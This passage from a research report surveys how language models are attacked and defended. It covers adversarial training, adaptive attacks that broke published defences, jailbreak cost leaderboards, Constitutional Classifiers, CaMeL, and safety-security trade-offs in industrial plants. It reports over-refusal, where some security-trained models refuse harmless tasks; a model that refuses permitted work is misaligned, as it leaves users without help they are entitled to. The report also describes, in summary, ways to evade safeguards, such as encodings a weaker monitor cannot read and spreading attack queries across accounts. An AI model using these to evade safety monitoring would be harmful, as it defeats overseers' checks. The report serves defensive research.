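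The search also gives only a lower limit on the maximum loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings, and the search tests at most about 8,000 of them per example. It does far better than blind guessing because it uses the model's weights to pick promising changes, but it can still miss the worst string. A real attacker can search for longer, put the string somewhere else or write ordinary sentences instead.

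### Does scale favour the defender?

Howe and colleagues studied Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They gave both families four classification tasks: spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, and picking the more harmless. Only Pythia did two further classification tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and comparing the lengths of two words. They also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

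They used three attacks. The first tried random strings. The second, introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2023, used the model's weights to search for a string. The third, BEAST, built a string token by token without using the weights.

Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the weight-based search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the task was comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models did refuse more reliably under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those models had already received.

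Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of resistance. But each round took so much more computation for a larger model that the total was still higher.

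The resistance carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack than the one used in training. When the researchers moved the string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and some small ones stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, though they ran this test only once per model because it was expensive.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of examples as the developer used more computation for adversarial training. For every model size they tested, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. Attackers therefore gain when both sides double their computation on a model of fixed size.

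Larger models moved the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for chatbots. The comparison is also a little unfair to the defender, who trains a model once for all its users, while the attacker in this experiment had to spend compute on each input separately.

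### Twelve published defences

The search in a training loop at least targets the current model, but many published defences have faced only attacks that somebody else designed for a different model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attackers. Some defences added instructions to the prompt or filtered inputs, others used a secret test, and three trained the model on attacks. For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to work, including automated searches and attacker models trained by reinforcement learning. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

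Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Defences that trained on attacks did no better than the rest. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every request in a standard collection, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign is a model trained to ignore instructions in material marked as untrusted. A fixed attack succeeded against it 2% of the time, and an adaptive one 96% of the time. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents that searched for attacks automatically also defeated an adversarially trained model.

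Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern as in image recognition, where training on weak attacks or attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against an attacker who adapted. Training gave meaningful resistance only when the training loop included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack that search covered.

The study deliberately gave attackers large computing budgets and didn't measure the resources each success took, so it doesn't show that these defences are useless against someone with little money or patience. But its automated attacks may understate the danger. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on every scenario. A defence counted as broken if any one of several hundred people got through, which is a harsh standard but one that a public chatbot has to meet.

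### Reasoning over written rules

No training set can contain every attack, so some developers try to teach a model principles that it can apply to new attacks. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful, shows it the relevant safety rules alongside each request, and collects its reasoning and answers. It then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the best examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that another model, which can see the rules, rates highly.

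This could help with mismatched generalisation, since a rule applies to a request however it is worded. In OpenAI's example, its o1 model decodes a disguised request, identifies the trick and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreak prompts better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused fewer harmless requests. However, a standard set can't adapt to the model as a determined attacker would, so these results are weak evidence of how well o1 would resist one.

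Later evaluations are less encouraging. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small open models on reasoning written by seven other models. The trained models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, which resembled their behaviour before training. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time.

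Pathmanathan and Huang took this inconsistency as a sign that the models could do better, and used it to improve them. Picking whichever of eight answers looked least like the original model's behaviour cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. It also lowered scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. But the same inconsistency helps attackers who can repeat a request.

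It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributes to the decision. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using its internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model went on to refuse and one it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

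An early decision can still be a good one, because many requests are easy to judge. But with reasoning turned on, three of the four models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth became more willing to refuse both, so none improved on both kinds. The study didn't focus on jailbreaks, and its models came from several developers with different training methods, so it doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's results for o1. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a model that writes about its rules is using them to decide.

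### Ranking the sources of instructions

Rules about harmful content don't specify whose instructions an email assistant should follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training a model to rank instructions by their source. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so a stranger's code can do anything the owner's can. In the original ranking, the company's instructions came first, then the user's, then any text returned by a tool, such as a web page. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

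Models did not follow such rankings reliably at first. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that they were inconsistent even in simple conflicts, such as when one instruction required an answer in English and another required French. Adding levels also creates more conflicts that a model must learn to resolve. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which gives ten pairs of sources to rank, compared with three in the original scheme.

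OpenAI researchers have since combined the ranking with adversarial training. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), they gave GPT-5-Mini simple tasks with a rule from a high-ranked source, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacker model then tried lower-ranked messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, revising them after each failure until it stopped or ran out of tries. Reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-5-Mini for keeping to the rule. A short program checked each answer, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't earn a reward by fooling a judge.

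The trained model did well on attacks it hadn't seen. On a fixed set of planted instructions, the share it resisted rose from 44% to 100%. A better test used 127 paid people, who could refine their attacks and earned a bonus for succeeding. They broke 36.2% of tasks on the original model, averaging 33 attempts per task, and 11.7% on the trained model, averaging 52. Training substantially improved the model's resistance to human attackers who adapt, but it still failed on more than one task in ten despite its perfect score on the fixed test.

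### Stronger attacks and a better objective

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how attacks are used to train Meta-SecAlign, which two of them had helped to build. Its training objective, like RLHF's, penalises the model for moving far from the original model. But the original model tends to obey instructions planted in documents, so the penalty pulls the new model towards obeying them too. Wei and colleagues had noticed a similar conflict between this penalty and learning to refuse.

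The developer plants the instructions used in training, so a clean copy of every document is available. Chen and colleagues therefore set the target

P_target(answer | attacked document) = P_original(answer | clean document).

Under this target, the model should respond to an attacked document as the original model would respond to the clean version. The penalty now preserves the original model's usefulness but not its weakness to attacks.

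They also replaced the fixed training attacks with a search. For each example, an attacker model proposed eight planted instructions at a time over 30 rounds, making 240 tries against the current version of the model being trained. They ran this search on Llama 3.1 8B, then reused the saved attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B without a new search. The table gives the success rates of a different automated attack, with 800 tries per example.

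| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, old objective (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Searched attacks, old objective | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Searched attacks, new objective | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Both changes mattered. The Qwen result also qualifies what Nasr and colleagues say about prepared attacks. Training on attacks prepared against one model protected another quite well, provided that the attacks were strong and the objective was right.

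Chen and colleagues attacked 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test of assistants that use tools, with the same kind of search that had defeated Meta-SecAlign in *The Attacker Moves Second*. With 800 tries per case, the search succeeded on 78.8% of cases against a Qwen model trained by Meta-SecAlign's method and 8.8% against the new model. The new model also resisted instructions written on images, although it had trained only on text. This is much better transfer than Howe and colleagues found when they moved a string to the beginning of an email.

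The tests covered only cases where the model knows which text is untrusted and the user is honest, so they don't cover jailbreaks. The main attackers were automated and had no access to the weights, and the contest results suggest that human attackers might do better. Many of the attacks that still worked resembled social engineering, making an unauthorised action look like a necessary part of the user's task. More training may help less against these attacks, because humans fall for them too.

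### What the training costs

A model can resist almost every attack by refusing almost every request. *IH-Challenge* tried to prevent this by including harmless requests that looked forbidden in the training and counting a refusal of them as a failure. Training without these requests raised average resistance to attack slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the helpfulness score from 77.3% to 61.3%.

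Even with those requests included, the training made the model slightly worse in some respects. On ordinary chat, its win rate against o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for matching users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its science and mathematics scores hardly changed. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, which seems fair, though a company with hundreds of millions of users might hesitate to accept them.

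Methods that train a model to reason about safety can have the same problem. Ri and colleagues found that several of them reduced harmful answers largely by making models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability, so greater resistance doesn't always require a less useful model. But they saw excessive refusals in some commercial models designed for security. In one test of assistants with only 60 harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 42 (70.0%), compared with 50 (83.3%) for GPT-5.5. Refusals accounted for much of the shortfall.

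The computation is practical, at least for small models. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 data-centre graphics processors, and reusing the saved attacks to train Qwen took seven hours on eight processors.

### Can defenders stay ahead?

A developer that hosts its own model can keep collecting new attacks and retraining on them after release. This can be enough even if every version can be broken, as long as each new attack stops working before it does much damage. If attackers take ten days on average to find a working attack on each new version, and the developer takes five days to notice and replace the model, the model is open to a known attack for a third of the time. Cutting the response to one day reduces this to one eleventh.

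Some evidence supports this reply. When Guo and colleagues froze their trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. A model that had changed in the meantime would have been a harder target, but they didn't test this and leave open what would happen if both sides trained at once.

Speed helps attackers too. Chen and colleagues found that their training raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. That would deter some people, but not a criminal after a company's invoices. They also built a version of the attack with cheaper models that can make all 800 tries on all 80 cases for less than $200, so an attacker could afford to repeat it after every update.

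Each update also has to preserve the old protection. Howe and colleagues kept earlier attacks in the pool for later rounds, but a developer may retrain a model for reasons unrelated to security. In the Tulu 3 experiment, later training removed much of the resistance from an earlier stage. The developer would have to run the attacks again after every retraining. The developer also has to learn of an attack before responding to it, which is harder when a successful attacker keeps it secret.

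Adding attacks to the training after a model's weights are published mostly fails to close the gap. The developer can release a more resistant version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

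## Where does the resistance of deployed models come from?

The best-defended commercial models of late 2026 resist attack far better than those of 2023. Much of the improvement, at least on the most dangerous topics, probably comes from safeguard layers around the model. The evidence for this source is weaker than the evidence for the improvement itself, because outside testers usually see only the text a company's interface returns and don't learn which part of the system refused.

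### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team broke publicly known jailbreak methods into 67 components and recombined them. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They screened these on small samples, then tested the ones that passed on 360 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five domains.

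| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost is for finding a universal jailbreak, which the attacker can then reuse. For cyber attacks alone, the cost on Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

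In the chemical and explosives domains, all four models judged nearly every request harmful and did not comply when the testers asked plainly. Grok and Gemini therefore did not mistake the requests for harmless ones when they broke. A tester who sent only plain requests in those domains would have rated all four models about equally.

The zeros are less conclusive than they look. Finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, by the statistical rule of three. The automatic judges were also strict compared with human labels, wrongly flagging 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missing 23.6% of real successes. If those rates applied to every attack, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and not count as universal.

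Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that repeatedly query the target and adapt to its answers to find a weakness. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but cost much more to run. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced one such attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The two strongest models withstood a large set of fixed attacks but did not face an adaptive attacker. A government that wanted the answers could easily afford $14,000 and could pay for the more expensive attacks too.

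### Break rates for newer models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for a larger and more recent group in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's tests on chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
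| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but they are for a single try. If tries were independent, which is doubtful, 50 attempts at the chemical test would break GPT-6.2 Astra about half the time and Gemini 4 Neon about 95% of the time. The rates cannot be compared directly with FAR.AI's results, because a break on one request is a much smaller success than a universal jailbreak, and a model can fail on a few requests without having a universal jailbreak.

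Gray Swan also runs public contests. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Only 1,179 participants broke a model. Some of the others may have given up early, but the average still combines people with very different skills, and developers need to worry most about the most skilled.

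### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures resistance by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the first. The second required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours.

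That is about a fortyfold increase, but seven hours is still less than a working day. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that the same experts needed five hours to jailbreak a single model for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. If the model's resistance came from a general disposition to behave well, the gap should have been smaller. The institute notes that some monitoring models cover only one category of harm, which would produce this pattern. The gap doesn't prove that monitoring was responsible, though, because developers can also concentrate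 their training on biology, and requests with few legitimate uses are easier to refuse without annoying honest users.

FAR.AI found a similar pattern in successive versions of Grok. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. The defences in biology had improved, but the system as a whole had not become more secure.

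The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to explain the resistance. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, differences in scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Topics with weaker defences may still be dangerous. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four refused at first, but within 12 hours on each platform the investigators had obtained information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. Models from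 two of those brands withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks that summer. The results are compatible because the investigators adapted as they went, needed far less than a universal jailbreak, and asked about subjects that are harder to separate from ordinary conversation than nerve agents are.

### Which part refused?

Timm and colleagues tested each company's system as a whole, including any filters. In its announcement, FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. That is a reasonable inference from what the companies have made public, but the test cannot separate the effect of a model's training from the effect of its filters. Companies may also have defences that they don't disclose, partly because describing them would help attackers.

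Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests commercial models through their developers' own interfaces and tries to distinguish refusals written by the model from those returned by the interface. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. One of its five component tests uses common jailbreak techniques.

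This distinction is useful, but it doesn't show how many refusals depend on the interface. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests. The interface blocks 60, the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40, and 10 get answers. The interface accounts for two thirds of the refusals, but nobody knows how the model would have responded to the 60 blocked requests. It might have refused all of them or none, so the model alone would have refused between 30 and 90 of the 100.

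If the interface's filters block a share b of requests and the model refuses a share m, the model would refuse between m and m + b without the filters. When b is small, this range is narrow and most of the resistance must come from the model. When b is large, as in systems with the most active filters, the range is too wide to show how much of the resistance comes from the model.

A tester can measure how much of a deployed model's resistance comes from its filters by running the same attacks on the same trained model with the filters on and then off. Normally only the developer can arrange this. Some developers give evaluators special access, but not always the kind that would help here. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Chinese company Z.ai has shared a version with neither harmlessness training nor filters. Comparing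 that version with the public product would show the combined effect of training and filters, but separating their effects would require a third version with the training and without the filters.

### How classifiers screen a conversation

Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind for Constitutional Classifiers, a system it introduced in January 2025. The developers first write a list of forbidden content, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of sample requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. The developers then train two classifiers on these samples. One reads what the user types. The other reads the answer as the deployed model produces it and estimates after each token whether the answer is becoming harmful. If the estimate passes a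 threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The model's training therefore stopped 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest.

Here most of the resistance clearly came from the layers. However, the model dates from 2024, and developers have improved their training since. Anthropic also generated the attacks by methods similar to those it used to train the classifiers, so the results probably overstate how well the classifiers work. Human attackers were more inventive, and one participant in a public contest the following month found a universal jailbreak.

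A filter that screens requests from millions of honest users also has to be accurate on harmless requests. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 19,000 extra refusals in five million harmless conversations. They also raised the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic's next version, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. Its main classifier reads the question and the answer together, because an attacker can break a harmful request into pieces that look harmless or get the model to disguise its answer. Running this classifier on every conversation would take a lot of compute, so the system first tests the model's internal activations, which takes little extra compute because the model produces them anyway. It sends only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. Anthropic reported that this used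 about one fortieth as much compute as running the main classifier on every conversation. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.05%, or 2,500 in five million.

The two classifiers in the original system are separate from the model, so an attacker has to find text that the model understands and the classifiers don't. The UK AI Security Institute points out that this can become easier as models improve. If a company puts a weaker monitor in front of a very capable model, the attacker and the model may share a language or encoding that the monitor can't read. A test on the model's activations should be harder to evade this way, since whatever the model understands is in principle available to the test.

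Such a test also makes it harder to separate the model from the safeguard. A classifier that reads the model's activations can act on the model's internal judgement of harm even when the model answers. The resistance then depends on something the model has learned, although the model's own answer would have been unsafe.

Hosting a model also lets the developer watch for attacks in progress. A search like Boundary Point Jailbreaking has to query the live system many times, and many of those queries will look suspicious. A developer that examines whole accounts, not only single messages, may notice the search and stop it before it succeeds. An attacker can make detection less likely by spreading the queries over many accounts.

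### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Filters for dangerous content help much less against prompt injection, where the planted instruction may look harmless. In August 2025 Anthropic tested an assistant that operated a web browser for its user. New safeguards, which included better standing instructions and permission checks as well as classifiers, reduced the share of prompt injections that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. That roughly halved the rate, compared with a nearly twentyfold cut in the jailbreak test.

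Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a planted instruction, and to design the assistant so that it can do little harm when this happens.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and their collaborators, separates the user's instructions from everything else the assistant reads. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the latest invoice to her accountant. One language model sees only this request and writes a program that finds the latest invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the file. A second model reads the emails and picks out the details the program needs, but it cannot use any tools. If an email contains an instruction to also send the invoice to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model cannot add steps to the program.

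An attacker could still try to corrupt a detail. If the program looks for the accountant's address in her emails, a forged message might supply the wrong one. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks these records against security rules. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted email unless the user approves.

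The protection comes from ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. On the AgentDojo test, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an assistant without this protection. That drop is noticeable, but it may well be acceptable for an assistant with access to a company's bank account.

CaMeL's guarantee is only as good as its rules, and it covers what the assistant does, not everything it tells the user, so a planted sentence could still make a summary of an email wrong. The design also works less well for some tasks. If the user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the assistant can't write the whole program before reading the email. The user then has to approve actions one by one, and people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. CaMeL also doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the untrusted person is the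 user.

Simpler limits use the same idea. An assistant that can read strangers' emails but cannot send anything has no way to forward an invoice. It is also less useful, so a developer has to decide for each tool whether the convenience justifies the risk.

### Models without layers

All these protections work only if someone runs them, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose not to. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

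Artificial Analysis runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would. Its results for open models therefore reflect only their trained behaviour, while its results for commercial models may also reflect filters. When a closed model beats an open one on the index, part of the difference may come from filters rather than better training. These results still overstate open models' resistance, because a real attacker could also retrain them.

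The safeguards layered on closed models restrict access to a dangerous capability only until an open model has it too. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The institute nevertheless thinks the delay is valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare before a capability becomes cheap and widely available. For open models, it points to early evidence that developers can remove certain harmful material from the pretraining data, so the model never learns the dangerous skill and an attacker has less to recover. It is not yet clear how precisely this works, or whether developers can do it without removing knowledge that honest users need.

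## When do safety and security conflict or diverge?

A protection against attackers can hinder honest users or even make an accident more likely. Plant engineers have faced this problem for decades and have terms for it.

### Four kinds of interaction

In 2010, Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou named four ways safety and security can interact, according to *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015). *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) uses the same four, and Kolb and colleagues took the list from that survey.

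Conditional dependency means that safety relies on security, or the reverse. Li and Hankin illustrate this with an imaginary pipeline that has a pump and a valve, each with its own controller. If a sensor reads abnormal pressure, the pump must stop and the valve must close. Normally the pump's controller sends an alarm to a control centre, which orders both to shut off. An attacker who jams the connection to the control centre disables this protection, so this part of the pipeline's safety depends on a secure connection.

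Safety and security are mutually reinforcing when a measure taken for one also serves the other. If staff at the Saudi refinery had left the key switches on the safety controllers in the right position, the switches would have stopped the intruders. They would also have stopped a technician from loading the wrong program by mistake. Similarly, engineers fit spring-loaded relief valves to protect against accidents, but the valves also help against attacks, because they open at the same pressure whether a sensor has failed or an attacker has altered the controller's program.

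Antagonism occurs when a measure that improves safety weakens security, or the reverse. As a backup for when the imaginary pipeline's control centre cannot be reached, the pump's controller stops the pump and tells the valve's controller directly to close the valve. A security patch on the link between the two controllers could accidentally block that link. If an attacker also jammed the main connection, the order to close the valve would never arrive. Li and Hankin score the pipeline by subtracting the number of requirements it breaks from the number it meets. The patch raises the security score from −3 to −2 and lowers the safety score from 1 to 0. Every requirement has the same weight, so the scores can reveal a conflict but can't show whether safety or security matters more.

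Safety and security are independent when neither affects the other, as with a handrail on a staircase and a password on payroll records. Kolb and colleagues require more than statistical independence. If an explosion requires both a gas leak and a failed alarm, the leak and the failure may be statistically independent, but they don't count as independent here because preventing either one prevents the explosion.

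These labels describe particular measures and not safety and security as a whole. The same small pipeline supplied examples of both dependency and antagonism.

### The locked door

A door is the standard example of a conflict between safety and security. Locking it keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire.

Suppose that staff sometimes work late in a shop with one door, which needs a key from either side. Let f be the number of fires per year that start while people are inside, and F the extra loss in such a fire if the door is locked. Let b be the number of attempted burglaries per year, and B the extra loss from each if the door is unlocked. On average, locking the door is the cheaper choice if

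bB > fF.

Say there is one such fire in 1,000 years, with an extra loss of $5 million. Locking the door then costs 0.001 × $5,000,000, or $5,000 a year. If a burglar tries the door once in five years and would take goods worth $10,000, leaving it unlocked costs 0.2 × $10,000, or $2,000 a year. This shop should leave the door unlocked. A jeweller who would lose $100,000 per burglary faces a cost of $20,000 a year and, by this calculation, should lock it. (Many people would refuse to trade lives against jewellery at any price, which is one reason why building codes don't usually leave the choice to the owner.)

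The calculation treats the two rates as fixed, which is reasonable for fires but not for burglars. Locking a door doesn't make fires more common, but burglars may learn that a door is always unlocked. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, make a related point: the usual formula for risk, likelihood times consequence, assumes that the two are independent, but a bigger prize gives attackers more reason to try. If the jeweller attracts one attempt every year instead of one every five years, an unlocked door costs $100,000 a year.

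A third design removes most of the conflict. A door with a push bar opens from the inside at any time but needs a key from the outside. Suppose the bar jams in 2% of fires, and a burglar gets in on 10% of attempts, by force or because somebody has wedged the door open. The table gives the average yearly cost at the original burglary rate, generously assuming that an ordinary lock keeps out every burglar.

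| Door | Ordinary shop | Jeweller |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Locked | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Opens only from the inside | $300 | $2,100 |

The push bar is better for both owners than either of the other designs, so they no longer need to agree on how likely a fire is. Unlike an ordinary lock, it stops people breaking in without stopping people escaping a fire, because the two groups go through the door in opposite directions.

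An airliner's reinforced cockpit door gives control to the people inside, on the assumption that the danger comes from outside. The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525* explains that crew members in the cabin can enter a code on a keypad, but the pilot in the cockpit must confirm the request. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, alone at the controls, locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Metropolitics' *The Dangers of Security* notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization had required reinforced doors, and this one kept out everyone who might have intervened.

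Many buildings use electronic locks that release when an alarm detects a fire. This protects the people inside but gives an attacker a way to open the door. Fire Science Show (2024), a podcast on fire engineering, raises the possibility of an attacker who uses fire as a decoy or a tool, and Kolb and colleagues mention attackers setting off a fire alarm to release a lock. A push bar doesn't have this weakness, because an alarm doesn't change who can come in.

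### Where plants meet these conflicts

Menon and Vidalis list about twenty areas in which safety and security goals tend to conflict over the life of a safety-critical system. Patching is probably the most familiar. Security staff want to install a patch as soon as a weakness becomes known, but safety rules require engineers to revalidate the changed system first, and the more important the system is to safety, the more thorough they must be. If a new patch arrives every 30 days and revalidation takes 60, the system is always about two patches behind. Even adding a program to the list of permitted ones counts as a change. Safety engineers also try not to alter their development tools during a project, which gives attackers plenty of time to exploit a weakness in them.

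Safety and security can also conflict over access. Kolb and colleagues note that passwords protect patients' records but get in the way during an emergency, and an operator who has to log in while an alarm is sounding has the same problem. Internet-connected sensors let engineers monitor a power plant's safety remotely, but each connection is also a possible way in for an attacker.

Encryption protects an industrial plant's messages, but it adds complexity and takes time. Safety engineers need to know the longest time a shutdown command could take. Some attackers work out a secret key by timing the calculations that use it. Adding a random delay is one defence, but it makes the longest time harder to establish. A random delay with a fixed upper limit might meet both needs if the shutdown deadline allows for it.

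When a computer in a plant is hacked, security staff usually want to isolate it or switch it off. But other equipment may depend on that computer, so a sudden shutdown may be unsafe, and safety engineers would want to bring the whole plant to a safe state first. Security staff also sometimes let an attack continue so that they can study it or protect something more valuable, while safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm go on.

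A failure of this kind took Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, trace the outage to a faulty update that an automatic checker should have caught. An internal safety procedure then took down the name servers that other computers use to find Facebook's services. Engineers couldn't log in remotely to repair the fault, so they had to go to the machines in person.

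Arnaboldi and Aspinall describe the loss of remote access as a security response that clashed with the repair. Janardhan's account for Facebook, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, differs slightly. He blames earlier work to keep intruders out, which also slowed down the company's staff. He thought better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

Menon and Vidalis suggest resolving such conflicts through defence in depth, the use of several overlapping protections. Engineers might decide one conflict in favour of safety, then add a layer of security to compensate. For example, a plant that must wait 60 days for a patch could cut the affected controller off from the office network in the meantime. This is sensible advice, but adding layers can also cause problems. *Are safety and security in industrial systems antagonistic or complementary issues* lists the accumulation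 of barriers, false alarms and more complicated operating procedures among its examples of conflict. Menon and Vidalis also say that their list shows where conflicts are likely, not that every system has them, and they don't estimate how often each occurs.

### Different evidence, different habits

Safety and security would differ even if their measures never conflicted. A pump that has failed twice a year for ten years will probably fail about twice next year if nobody changes it. Ten years without a break-in is much weaker evidence about next year, because somebody may publish a new way to break in tomorrow. Qi and colleagues say that accident risks are relatively stable once engineers have identified them, whereas attackers keep changing their methods. Menon and Vidalis say that the likelihood of an attack depends on factors such as whether a weakness is publicly known, whether a patch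 is available and even the time of day.

This contrast is less sharp for AI models because developers replace them every few months, and one version's accident record may not apply to the next. But each accident record still applies to its own version for as long as people use the model in the same way, while a version's record against attackers can go out of date within hours.

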